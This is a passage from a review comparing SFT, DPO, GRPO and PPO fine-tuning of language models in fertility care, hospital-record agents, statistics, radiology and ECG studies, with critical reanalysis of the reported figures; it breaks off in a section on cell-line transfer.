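The most detailed medical comparison is *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, in the version published in September 2026. The researchers collected 19,800 records from a hospital in Chengdu, China, dating from 2020 to 2022, and kept 8,201 after cleaning. Each record gave the patient's age, weight, hormone levels, ultrasound report and medical history. From these the model had to produce five results:

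- the type of infertility (primary, secondary or other)
- an initial diagnosis in free text
- a treatment strategy, chosen from 11 variants of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and related procedures
- a regimen, chosen from 12 drug protocols for stimulating the ovaries
- the starting dose of gonadotropin, the hormone used for that stimulation

The model also had to explain its reasoning. Writing thousands of example explanations would have taken doctors too long, so ChatGPT-4o wrote them, guided by six cases that specialists had worked through. ChatGPT-4o also translated the Chinese notes into English.

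The researchers started with OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model built on Llama 3. After SFT, they ran the model on its training cases and selected 1,678 samples for the next stage: 50 involving rare treatments, 628 from categories that the model often confused, and 1,000 from a general mixture. DPO and GRPO both started from the SFT model and used these samples. The GRPO reward weighted the treatment strategy and the regimen at 0.3 each and the infertility type and the dose at 0.2 each, with partial credit for close doses. It ignored the diagnosis and the reasoning.

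The researchers kept 821 cases for the final test. They also tried the SFT model with treatment guidelines in the prompt and an instruction to use them only when unsure.

| Measure | SFT | SFT with guidelines | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type, accuracy | 92.57% | 90.83% | 92.20% | 92.57% |
| Treatment strategy, accuracy | 73.81% | 74.76% | 75.03% | 76.49% |
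| Regimen, accuracy | 63.70% | 59.44% | 60.90% | 62.36% |
| Average accuracy of these three | 76.69% | 75.01% | 76.04% | 77.14% |
| Average macro-F1 of these three | 49.70 | 43.03 | 48.75 | 50.64 |
| Diagnosis, at least one match | 87.45% | 87.21% | 41.29% | 89.40% |
| Diagnosis, all match | 16.08% | 16.09% | 4.63% | 20.32% |
| Dose, mean absolute error (units) | 43.88 | 48.38 | 45.12 | 44.94 |

### A lead of eleven decisions

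In their abstract, the researchers illustrate GRPO's lead with its scores for infertility type, regimen, treatment strategy and dose. Of these, GRPO beats SFT only on treatment strategy. The two tie on infertility type, and SFT scores higher on regimen and dose.

GRPO's lead in average accuracy was 0.45 points, or 11 more correct decisions out of 2,463. It made 22 more correct choices of treatment strategy and 11 fewer correct choices of regimen. The gain in treatment strategy was statistically significant when tested alone (p = 0.020), but not after correction for the researchers' nine comparisons (p = 0.118).

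Those 22 cases came mainly from standard IVF, the recorded treatment for 483 of the 821 test patients. The GRPO model identified 443 of these patients, 25 more than the SFT model. For standard ICSI, a procedure in which a single sperm is injected into the egg, it identified 52 of 96 cases, compared with 61 for the SFT model. GRPO had therefore mainly shifted the model towards the most common answer, although correct choices also rose from 7 to 10 out of 16 for embryo testing for single-gene disorders. For patients who received a combination of IVF and ICSI, correct choices fell from 1 to 0 out of 16, even though the researchers had included 25 such cases in the training selection specifically to improve this category.

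The researchers hypothesise that performance on ICSI suffered because semen results appeared only in the free-text notes, while most of the structured data described the woman. The SFT model was given the same notes, so this does not by itself explain why GRPO made the problem worse.

None of the models learned to choose a regimen well, with macro-F1 scores between 5.9 and 8.3 on that decision. The GRPO model scored 6.9. With 12 categories, a model that named the same regimen for every patient and was right 62 per cent of the time would score 6.4. Accuracy of over 60 per cent therefore mostly reflects how common one regimen was at this hospital.

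Although GRPO training rewarded accurate doses, it led to a slightly larger average dose error than SFT. The difference is well within the statistical uncertainty. The reward also treats an error of 60 units the same as one of 300, whereas the larger error raises the average more. All four versions missed the recorded dose by more than 40 units on average, although doctors usually adjust it in steps of 25.

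GRPO's clearest gain was in diagnosis, which the reward did not cover. The share of cases in which every diagnosis matched rose by 4.24 percentage points, or about 35 patients. ChatGPT-4o judged these matches, and the researchers report no significance test for them.

### Why DPO lost the diagnosis

After DPO, the share of cases with at least one matching diagnosis fell from 87.45 to 41.29 per cent. Accuracy on the three categories changed by less than 3 points, so measuring it alone would not have revealed this drop.

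The preference pairs are a plausible cause. The general mixture contained at least 700 answers from the SFT model with a single wrong field and 300 with none. DPO seems to have treated the recorded answer as preferred and the model's own as rejected. If so, the two answers in many pairs would have been almost identical, and some would have differed only in wording. The risk of likelihood displacement is highest when the answers are this similar. A free-text diagnosis may be more exposed to it than a choice from a short list, because it can be worded in many ways. The researchers did not report whether the preferred answers became less likely, so this explanation remains a guess.

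To check whether DPO had simply trained for too short a time, they ran it for longer:

| DPO training | Infertility type | Treatment strategy | Regimen | Dose error (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass | 92.2% | 75.0% | 60.9% | 45.12 |
| 2 passes | 72.0% | 12.0% | 38.0% | 55.50 |
| Up to 10 passes, with early stopping | 53.6% | 9.4% | 18.0% | 58.45 |

Naming standard IVF for every patient would have given 59 per cent accuracy on treatment strategy, so the model's 12 per cent is far worse than always giving the most common answer. Early stopping, which is meant to end training when the loss on held-out pairs stops improving, did not prevent the collapse. This would be consistent with likelihood displacement, which the loss does not reflect.

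The test rules out undertraining as the reason for DPO's weak results. Because the researchers varied only the length of training, it does not show how well DPO could have done with other preference pairs, another learning rate or another β.

### Two doctors and 100 cases

Two specialists in reproductive medicine, both co-authors of the study, then reviewed 100 of the test cases without knowing which model had written which answer. They compared the SFT model, the GRPO model and the plan in the patient's chart. The review did not include DPO, so the doctors' preferences do not show whether DPO or GRPO is better.

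The doctors chose the SFT answer as the best in 51.2 per cent of cases, the GRPO answer in 26.2 per cent and the charted plan in 22.6 per cent. On a five-point scale, they rated the SFT answers slightly higher than the GRPO answers for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08) and feasibility of the treatment (4.21 against 4.09), but neither difference was significant after correction (p = 0.07 and 0.06). They flagged unsupported statements slightly less often in judgements of GRPO answers (15 per cent) than in judgements of SFT answers (18.5 per cent). They classed 10 of the 67 flagged cases as potentially unsafe.

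The two doctors agreed only weakly. They gave the same score 41 per cent of the time, and their weighted kappa was 0.05, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all scores are 4 or 5, as they were here, but two measures designed for that situation were still only 0.26 and 0.32. Much of the overall preference for SFT came from one doctor, who preferred it in 77.5 per cent of direct comparisons between the two models, while the other preferred it in 54 per cent.

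The researchers use the term "alignment paradox" for training that raises a model's scores while lowering doctors' trust in its answers. They suggest that GRPO did not encourage the model to preserve good reasoning because the reward covered only the final decisions. That is plausible, but the paradox exists only if accuracy really rose and quality really fell, and the evidence for each is thin. A side result supports the broader point that the scores and the doctors' ratings measure different things. The doctors rated the SFT model's treatment plans 4.23 on average when the dose matched the chart exactly and 4.19 when it did not. For GRPO, the figures were 4.07 and 4.10.

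The low rating of the charted plans does not mean that the models make better decisions than physicians. The patients' doctors made the decisions in those plans, but ChatGPT-4o drafted the reasoning, which specialists then edited. The researchers warn that completeness and presentation may have influenced the choice. They call the review exploratory and consider none of the models ready for clinical use. All 8,201 records came from one hospital, so the study did not test the models on outside data.

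### Agents that search hospital records

GRPO had a much larger advantage over DPO in a study of agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in several steps. In *EHR-RobustGym*, Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to MIMIC-IV, the hospital database used in the billing-code study. To answer a question, an agent had to write and run database queries, read the results and decide when it had enough evidence.

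The questions come in pairs. The first in each pair has an answer in the records. The second changes one condition so that the records no longer support any answer, and the agent must return an empty result. In one example, an agent has to find the first insulin dose given after a patient's blood potassium first rose above 6.0. A careless agent reports the 09:00 dose, although the high reading came at 10:00 and no insulin followed it.

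Each model therefore has two scores, its success rates on answerable and on unanswerable questions. An empty result counts as a success only if the agent's own queries have shown why no answer exists. GPT-4.1 returned an empty result for 80.6 per cent of the unanswerable questions but scored 28.5 per cent, because it had adequate evidence in only about a third of those cases.

The researchers first trained five small models with 250 SFT updates on successful runs by stronger models such as GPT-5.4. They then trained each resulting checkpoint separately with DPO, PPO and GRPO for another 250 updates, using the same learning rate and the same 1,000 new questions. For DPO, the preferred answer was a stronger model's successful run and the rejected answer was a failed run by one of the five small models. For PPO and GRPO, the model attempted each question eight times and received a reward of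 1 for each success and 0 for each failure.

The table gives success on answerable questions first and on unanswerable ones second, each measured on 1,008 test questions:

| Model | Original | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then PPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.2%, 0.0% | 30.6%, 19.9% | 34.0%, 8.3% | 39.4%, 34.0% | 47.4%, 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5%, 0.5% | 33.8%, 22.8% | 23.5%, 33.9% | 29.9%, 22.8% | 51.8%, 39.5% |
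| Qwen3-14B | 12.1%, 5.9% | 42.4%, 34.7% | 43.1%, 51.2% | 70.4%, 62.6% | 67.9%, 54.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.0%, 0.6% | 48.8%, 40.3% | 49.5%, 54.8% | 62.8%, 58.5% | 62.8%, 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1%, 0.3% | 52.5%, 31.8% | 25.3%, 45.2% | 25.1%, 23.1% | 49.1%, 39.7% |

GRPO beat DPO by 13 to 28 points on answerable questions with all five models. Half of the test questions came from six templates absent from training, and GRPO also beat DPO on those. On unanswerable questions, GRPO beat DPO with three models but did worse with Qwen3-32B and Llama.

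The rates of empty results partly explain this split. On unanswerable questions, Qwen3-32B returned an empty result 69 per cent of the time after SFT, 86 per cent after DPO and 45 per cent after GRPO. Some of DPO's successes therefore came from the model returning empty results more often. When the model returned an empty result, it had adequate evidence in 84 per cent of cases after GRPO, compared with 63 per cent after DPO. Which model is better for a hospital depends on whether an invented answer does more harm than a missing one.

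DPO on the same preference pairs had the opposite effect on Qwen3-4B, cutting its rate of empty results from 38 to 10 per cent. The same data can therefore make one model too cautious and another too bold, which is a reason to check both kinds of question after DPO.

GRPO's gains were also uneven. It did slightly worse than SFT with Llama on answerable questions and with Qwen3-32B on unanswerable ones. PPO did best on the two largest models. Qiao and colleagues trained each combination only once, so a second run could change some of these rankings.

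### A statistics model for which DPO did better

The strongest claim in favour of DPO comes from outside medicine. Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, adapted the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to statistics. Throughout, they tested its knowledge of statistics with 287 multiple-choice questions from practice tests for AP Statistics, an introductory university-level course in the US. They also tracked its general abilities with the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and the school science questions in ARC.

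The researchers prepared several SFT versions with different data mixtures. Every version improved the statistics score and lowered the GSM8K score. They then tried GRPO on two versions and DPO on three, and concluded that DPO consistently did better and restored general abilities that SFT had damaged.

| Training | AP Statistics | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct) | 37.63% | 64.44% | 43.60% |
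| SFT version 2 | 39.72% | 58.53% | 40.36% |
| Version 2, then GRPO (setting 1) | 40.07% | 55.42% | 39.85% |
| Version 2, then GRPO (setting 2) | 40.42% | 53.98% | 39.85% |
| Version 2, then GRPO (setting 3) | 40.07% | 57.16% | 35.32% |
| Version 2, then DPO | 40.07% | 57.85% | 40.27% |
| SFT version 3.3 | 41.46% | 53.60% | 36.77% |
| Version 3.3, then DPO | 41.46% | 57.24% | 41.13% |
| SFT version 3.4 | 41.11% | 54.59% | 40.61% |
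| Version 3.4, then DPO | 41.46% | 58.98% | 41.81% |

Only version 2 was trained with both DPO and GRPO. On AP Statistics, all four runs scored one or two questions above SFT. The methods differed more in their effects on general abilities. Every GRPO setting lowered the GSM8K score, by 1.4 to 4.6 points, and the third also lowered the ARC score by 5 points. DPO did less harm on this checkpoint, lowering both scores by less than a point.

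The recovery appears only in versions 3.3 and 3.4, on which Zeng and Huang did not try GRPO. It was also partial. With version 3.4, SFT had lowered the GSM8K score by 9.9 points, and DPO regained 4.4 of them. About half of the DPO pairs were mathematics problems, so some of the recovery may come from practice in mathematics rather than from a general property of DPO.

The data may also have put GRPO at a disadvantage. The SFT mixture for version 2 already included the statistics examples and GSM8K training problems that GRPO used next, so GRPO had little new material to learn from. When applied after SFT version 1, which used neither set, GRPO raised all three scores slightly, by 0.4 to 0.5 points.

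Zeng and Huang also trained two models from the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Applying DPO after SFT cut one model's GSM8K score from 33.9 to 27.9 per cent and the other's from 36.5 to 27.0 per cent. They suggest that a model which follows instructions poorly cannot interpret preference pairs.

In the health-record study, Qiao and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K. SFT on database queries had cut Qwen3-4B's score from 78.9 to 40.2 per cent. DPO lowered it further to 35.2 per cent and GRPO to 33.7 per cent. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, the score rose from 53.6 per cent after SFT to 74.5 per cent after DPO, but only to 55.1 per cent after GRPO. DPO can raise a general benchmark score considerably, but neither study shows that it does so reliably.

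### Faithful reasoning, or reasoning that matches the answer key

*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) compares the two methods on faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The comparison uses school mathematics, which is not a specialised field, but faithfulness also matters in medicine, where doctors may rely on a model's explanation to decide whether to trust the model.

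Four Qwen2.5 models were trained on GSM8K. DPO used about 1,200 preference pairs for three passes, and GRPO used a similar number of problems for one pass, with four answers generated for each problem. Two of GRPO's four rewards concerned the answer's format, and the other two concerned the numbers. The models were tested on 200 problems.

| Model size | Accuracy after DPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
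|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.5% | 25.0% |
| 3 billion | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| 7 billion | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| 14 billion | 74.0% | 75.5% |

DPO scored higher with the two smaller models and GRPO with the two larger ones, although the gap at 14 billion parameters is only three problems. The scores at 3 billion parameters are suspiciously low, given that the untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama model in Zeng and Huang's study solved 64 per cent of problems from the same benchmark. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the drop to using the same training settings for every model size. Answers in the wrong format could produce the same pattern, in which case the scores would partly measure formatting rather than mathematics.

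They measured faithfulness in two ways. An automatic check tested whether the model's reasoning logically implies the reference solution, and the largest model scored 0.491 after GRPO and 0.314 after DPO. Another language model, Gemma 3 27B, rated coherence and correctness, and GRPO again scored higher, at 0.748 to DPO's 0.576. They conclude that GRPO makes reasoning reflect the model's decision process more faithfully.

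The measures do not support that conclusion. Both assess the quality of the written reasoning, and a model could write an excellent solution unrelated to how it reached its answer. A direct test would intervene in the process, for example by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions the hint when it changes the answer. The mathematics study does show that the largest GRPO model wrote better explanations than the largest DPO model while solving almost the same number of problems. In the fertility study, GRPO's explanations were if anything slightly worse than those of the SFT model. The rewards may account for part of this contrast, because one reward in the mathematics study checked the numbers within the reasoning, while the fertility reward scored only the final decisions.

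### Why the winners differ

The reward probably explains much of GRPO's lead in the health-record study. The same scorer rewarded GRPO and PPO during training and graded the final test, so those models were optimised for exactly what the test measured. DPO received that signal only indirectly, through pairs of a strong model's successful run and a weak model's failed one, which can also differ in style, length and choice of queries.

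The source of the pairs also matters because the preferred runs came from much stronger models and most of the rejected ones from other small models, so little of the DPO training addressed the trained model's own mistakes. Qiao and colleagues partly tested this by letting each model generate its own data. Each model first trained on its successful runs, then went through two rounds of DPO on fresh pairs of its own successes and failures. Qwen3-14B reached 57.1 per cent on answerable questions, 14 points above ordinary DPO, and 46.7 per cent on unanswerable ones, 4.5 points below it. Both scores were still lower than GRPO's. However, this model had also received an extra round of SFT and more updates than the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pairs.

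DPO does not always work when the preference pairs come from a model's own mistakes. The fertility study appears to have used such pairs, and DPO made the diagnoses much worse. In the billing-code study, DPO on the model's own failures also lowered accuracy.

Unequal tuning makes all of these results harder to interpret. In the fertility study, GRPO's learning rate was 100 times DPO's, and the researchers did not search for better settings for either method. Zeng and Huang tried three GRPO settings on one checkpoint, and the ARC score varied by 4.5 points, as large as most of the differences they attribute to the choice of method. Mohammadi and colleagues gave both methods the same learning rate, but a rate that suits one loss may be too high or too low for the other. The amount of computation also differed. In the health-record study, DPO learned from 1,000 pairs prepared in advance, while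 GRPO generated and scored 8,000 new attempts.

The task limits how much any method can gain. A database query has a definite right answer, and the small models still failed on most questions after SFT, so GRPO had a reliable reward and plenty of room to improve. A fertility record contains one doctor's choice among several that may be reasonable, so similar patients may have received different regimens. This would explain why SFT, DPO and GRPO all scored within 3 points of one another in each of the three categories.

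Finally, some of the differences may be due to chance. With Qwen3-32B, PPO and GRPO used the same questions, reward and starting model and reached the same score on answerable questions, but PPO scored 21 points higher on unanswerable ones. If two such similar algorithms can differ that much after one run each, a 17-point gap between DPO and GRPO on the same questions is weak evidence that one method is better. Separating the causes would require several runs of each method, with DPO pairs drawn from the current model's answers, labelled by GRPO's reward and produced with the same amount of computation.

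## Transfer to other hospitals, datasets and kinds of text

Most of the gains described so far were measured on new cases from the same source as the training data. The fertility records all came from one hospital, and on CalcQA, an outside test of medical calculation, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. A hospital that adopts a model trained elsewhere needs to know how well it works on the hospital's own data. The evidence on transfer to new sources comes from one large experiment on general text and several medical and biological studies, and their results conflict.

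### From Reddit posts to news articles

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO, GRPO and SFT. They trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and tested each method on three shifts from a source domain, for which they had human preference labels, to a target domain, for which they had none:

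- **Summaries:** from Reddit posts to news articles
- **Advice:** from an engineering forum to a cooking forum
- **Safety:** from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence

For summaries and advice, GPT-5-nano compared each output with a text written by a person, and the score is the percentage of comparisons that the model won. The researchers call the source score minus the target score the generalisation gap. With Llama trained only on Reddit data, the results for summaries were:

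| Training | Reddit posts (source) | News articles (target) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO makes models specialise too much in the source they were trained on, and that GRPO prevents this. They attribute the difference to DPO training offline and GRPO training on-policy.

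However, DPO did almost exactly as well as GRPO on news articles, with both scoring about 22 points higher than the SFT model they started from. GRPO's gap is smaller because it improved by only 3 points on Reddit posts, compared with 30 for DPO. PPO's gap is negative because it made the model worse at summarising Reddit posts. A developer who needed only news summaries would have little reason to prefer any of the three, but one who also needed Reddit summaries would choose DPO.

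The pattern also depends on the model. With OLMo, DPO's gap on the same task was at most about one point, while GRPO's was 8.3 points.

### Data from the target domain

Adding text from the target domain mattered more than the choice of method. When Llama's SFT data included news summaries as well as Reddit summaries, the SFT model's score on news rose from 36.07 to 57.31. DPO and GRPO had each added about as much after SFT on Reddit data alone.

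DPO and GRPO could still improve on this starting point, although their preference labels came only from Reddit. On news, DPO scored 68.50 and GRPO 60.74. With OLMo, DPO scored 66.90 and GRPO about 55.9. DPO had the larger gap in both cases but still produced the better news summaries. When the SFT data contained only news summaries, GRPO did better with Llama (63.09 against 56.82) and DPO did better with OLMo (60.40 against 52.14).

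The highest scores came from pseudo-labelling, in which a larger model wrote a summary of each news article. The researchers used that summary as the preferred answer and the original human summary as the rejected one. With Llama, SFT on the larger model's summaries reached 83.37 on news, GRPO 80.19 and DPO 78.50. DPO reached only 62.88 when the same larger model summarised Reddit posts instead, so most of the benefit came from the domain of the data. SFT reached 83.68 with a tenth of the data.

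These scores may overstate the improvement, because a language model wrote the preferred answers and another language model judged the results. The researchers checked the judge against people only on the advice task, where it agreed with them 62 to 80 per cent of the time.

Pseudo-labelling also made the summaries much more alike. The researchers generated 16 summaries of each text and scored how much they differed in meaning. The score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data and 0.24 after DPO. With pseudo-labels it fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 for the offline methods, but with GRPO it was 0.25. About a tenth of the pseudo-labelled summaries followed a stock pattern that began "The article discusses", whatever the topic. The larger model used this pattern equally often, while about 0.2 per cent of human summaries did. A uniform style may suit discharge summaries, but a template can leave out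 what is unusual about a patient.

### Failures that a general score misses

In the advice test, the judge's scores did not initially reflect a problem of style. Scores on the cooking forum were close to those on the engineering forum, which suggested that the models transferred well. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, however, a model trained with DPO on engineering answers wrote mostly about dripping fat, smoke and oven fires. After the researchers told the judge to penalise answers that did not suit a cooking forum, this model's score fell from 61.45 to 57.62, while the score of the model trained with DPO on pseudo-labelled cooking answers rose from 75.52 to 79.00. A general judge of medical answers could likewise reward a sound explanation that does not follow the conventions of the specialty.

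The safety test measured the percentage of answers that OpenAI's moderation service did not flag as unsafe. After GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime, Llama scored 43.9% on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence. With a reward model trained on pseudo-labelled answers about violence, it scored 99.8% and 95.6%. On-policy sampling alone therefore did little to transfer safe behaviour from one kind of request to another, and the result depended on which requests the reward model's training data covered.

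DPO undid some of the safety OLMo had gained from SFT on pseudo-labelled answers. OLMo's score on violence fell from 95.64 to 63.14 after DPO, but stayed above 95 with KTO and ORPO. The drop resembles the earlier experiment in which DPO on pairs of refusals made a model refuse less often, although Karouzos and colleagues did not check for likelihood displacement.

### Chest X-rays from three institutions

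The strongest warning about GRPO in medicine comes from Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*. They trained MedGemma-4B, a Google medical model that reads images, to list which of 14 labels, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart or "no finding", apply to a chest X-ray. The training images came from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital.

The SFT stage used 2,000 images with explanations written by Gemini 2.5, which had been given the correct labels. GRPO then used another 1,000 images and four answers per image. The main reward was the number of labels in both the answer and the correct list, divided by the number in either. If the correct labels were "edema" and "cardiomegaly" and the model answered "edema" and "pneumonia", the reward would be 1/3.

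Berger and colleagues tested the models on 518 images from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and 488 from the NIH Clinical Center. Both are other-source tests, because neither institution supplied training images. CheXpert uses the same 14 labels as the training data. The NIH collection has its own labels, and the researchers kept nine categories that they could match to CheXpert's. The middle column below averages the published CheXpert scores for these nine:

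| Model | CheXpert, 14 labels | CheXpert, nine shared labels | NIH, nine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, untuned | 0.362 | 0.302 | 0.243 |
| After SFT | 0.282 | 0.264 | 0.299 |
| After SFT and GRPO | 0.346 | 0.274 | 0.243 |
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.297 |

GRPO raised the macro-F1 score on CheXpert by 23 per cent but lowered it on NIH by 19 per cent. Berger and colleagues infer that GRPO taught the model CheXpert's way of labelling rather than radiology, and that careful SFT may be the better choice for hospitals.

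The untuned model's scores weaken that argument. SFT had lowered the CheXpert score from 0.362 to 0.282, and GRPO recovered most of the loss. On NIH images, GRPO cancelled the gain from SFT. Without either stage, a hospital would have had a model that scored slightly higher on CheXpert and equally well on NIH images.

The difference in labels also exaggerates the contrast between the two collections. About two thirds of GRPO's gain on CheXpert came from a single label, lung opacity, whose F1-score rose from 0.161 to 0.743. The untuned model had already scored 0.748 on this label, and the NIH test did not include it. On the nine shared labels, GRPO raised the CheXpert score only from 0.264 to 0.274. For these findings, GRPO therefore made little difference on CheXpert and worsened results on the NIH test, although the full averages suggest a trade-off between the two.

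GRPO also did little for images from the training source. On 500 validation images from MIMIC-CXR, macro-F1 rose from 0.253 to 0.258, and micro-F1 fell from 0.415 to 0.391. The improvement should have been clearest on these images if GRPO had taught the model the labelling convention thoroughly.

The drop on the NIH data is fairly consistent, since seven of the nine labels scored lower after GRPO than after SFT. But with fewer than 500 images, some findings must be rare. If ten images show a finding and the model reports it ten times, the F1-score is 0.3 when three of those reports are correct and 0.5 when five are. Berger and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these comparisons.

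### NV-Reason-CXR-3B

Berger and colleagues also cite NV-Reason-CXR-3B as evidence that the problem lies in reinforcement learning itself. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this model, which a team at NVIDIA built with far more data. Radiologists talked through 100 X-rays, and a language model rewrote about 100,000 MIMIC-CXR reports in the style of their transcripts. After SFT on this text, the team used GRPO to reward the model for naming the right abnormalities. They used CheXpert as their external test.

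In Berger and colleagues' tests, the model's score fell from 0.755 on CheXpert to 0.297 on NIH images. Differences between the label sets explain little of this drop, because the model scored 0.688 on CheXpert for the nine shared labels. A model that does well on data from one outside institution may therefore do poorly on data from another.

GRPO may not have caused the drop, however, because SFT could have caused the same specialisation, and Berger and colleagues had no score for the model before its GRPO stage. The final model also did about as well on NIH images as the best of their own models, and far better than the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B (0.062), from which NVIDIA had started. The project had also used some NIH images, since the 100 X-rays that the radiologists described came from that collection.

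### When a reward teaches the labelling convention

Berger and colleagues propose a plausible mechanism, though their evidence for it is thin. Two hospitals can label the same image differently. One may record "pneumonia" only when the report names it, while the other may also count a suspicious shadow. GRPO's reward measures only agreement with the recorded labels, so a policy that learns when a particular labelling program writes "pneumonia" receives the same reward as one that learns to recognise the disease, and group comparisons cannot distinguish the two.

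SFT in this study also exposed the model to the convention, because Gemini wrote the training explanations from the same labels. But SFT trained the model on every token of each explanation, and only a few of those tokens were labels. Under GRPO, the reward depended almost entirely on the labels. This difference could explain why the SFT model transferred better to NIH images.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ChestPheNoT*, found the opposite pattern with a similar reward. They trained small models to read written radiology reports and list the findings, state whether each was present, absent or uncertain, and quote the supporting text. CheXbert, a program that follows CheXpert's conventions, supplied the training labels for 22,000 MIMIC-CXR reports. GRPO rewarded agreement with those labels, and human annotators labelled the test reports. The F1-scores for findings that were present, using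 the 3-billion-parameter model, were:

| Test reports | Labelling scheme | SFT | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 685 from MIMIC-CXR | Same as in training | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| 350 from MIMIC-CXR | Different | 79.8 | 81.3 |
| 200 from the NIH | Different | 82.3 | 84.6 |

GRPO made no difference in the familiar setting but helped in the two unfamiliar ones. Two smaller models also improved on the NIH reports, by 1.5 and 2.9 points. The largest model scored 84.6 on those reports, compared with 82.6 for CheXbert, although CheXbert had produced its training labels. The evidence is modest, because Yu and colleagues trained each model only once and the 95 per cent interval for the largest model's NIH gain includes zero (−0.1 to +4.6 points).

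The task may also have been easier to transfer because a report usually names the finding, whereas a model that reads images has to recognise it. Yu and colleagues also converted the predictions to the second labelling scheme with published rules, which merge pneumonia into broader categories. This removed some of the difference between the conventions before scoring. Their result shows that a reward based on one convention need not harm transfer, but such a reward could still do so for models that read images.

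### Eight imaging types from one benchmark

In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B with GRPO on multiple-choice questions about one type of medical image, such as CT scans, and tested it on eight types, including MRI, ultrasound and photographs of skin. They repeated this for each type, then did the same with five types of question, such as diagnosis and naming a body part.

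Their overall averages include the type on which each model was trained, where accuracy was mostly above 90 per cent. Leaving those scores out gives a fairer picture of transfer:

| Model | Average across imaging types | Average across question types |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, untuned | 38.1% | 42.6% |
| SFT, as reported | 54.1% | 63.4% |
| GRPO, as reported | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| GRPO, without the type used in training | 66.1% | 69.5% |
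| Qwen2-VL-72B, untuned | 68.1% | 72.6% |

On unfamiliar imaging types, the tuned small model still scores far above the untuned model, but it no longer beats the model 36 times its size. A version trained to answer without written reasoning averages 68.8 per cent on these types, slightly above the large model. For SFT, only the average that includes the training type is available, so the table cannot show how much better GRPO transferred.

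All the questions came from one benchmark, OmniMedVQA, so the test varied the kind of image but not the question style or answer format. It did not measure how well a model trained on one hospital's CT scans performs on another hospital's.

Some of the transfer probably has little to do with medicine. Training only on CT scans raised the model's accuracy on skin images from 35.8 to 64.2 per cent. A model can learn little about skin disease from CT scans, so much of that gain may come from learning to handle multiple-choice questions in the required format. The rewards levelled off within 100 to 200 training steps, which fits this explanation. Lai and colleagues do not separate such gains from those due to better medical knowledge.

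### A second hospital in Shanghai

The clearest evidence that GRPO can help a model transfer between hospitals comes from a model that reads electrocardiograms. An inverted T wave can mean that the heart muscle is short of blood, but it often has a harmless cause. In *Differentiating Ischemic From Nonischemic T-Wave Inversion Using a Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-VL-2B to tell the two apart from the electrocardiogram and the accompanying clinical text. They called the resulting model ECG-R1.

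The researchers divided 12,917 cases from one Shanghai hospital by patient into training and test sets, and used 1,356 cases from a second Shanghai hospital only for testing. At both hospitals, the correct answer came from coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, rather than from programs that read reports.

| Training | First hospital | Second hospital | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
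| SFT of all weights, Qwen2-VL-2B | 68.52% | 61.45% | −7.07 |
| SFT with LoRA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.12% | 63.45% | −4.67 |
| GRPO, Qwen2-VL-2B | 75.21% | 72.93% | −2.28 |

GRPO scored highest at both hospitals, and its lead over full SFT grew from 6.7 points to 11.5. Its smaller drop therefore did not result from a low score at the source hospital, unlike in the news summaries. With test sets of this size, chance alone could explain GRPO's drop but not full SFT's.

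The second hospital was a mild test, though, because it is in the same city and its patients had almost the same average age and the same share of positive cases (48 per cent). The clinical text could include a cardiologist's impression, and Cheng and colleagues did not test the model with text alone, so they cannot show how much of the transfer came from reading the tracing.

It is also unclear whether the comparison isolates the effect of GRPO. The methods describe GRPO as an alternative to SFT, but the discussion of limitations describes an SFT model as the reference model. If GRPO started from that SFT model, ECG-R1 had an additional stage of training, which could account for some of its lead.

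### Cell lines that the model had not seen

In one biology study, GRPO made results on unfamiliar data worse. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to predict whether a drug makes a gene in a cancer cell more active, less active or neither. They applied GRPO using data from 45 cell lines, which are populations of cells grown in a laboratory from one original sample, and tested the model on five others.

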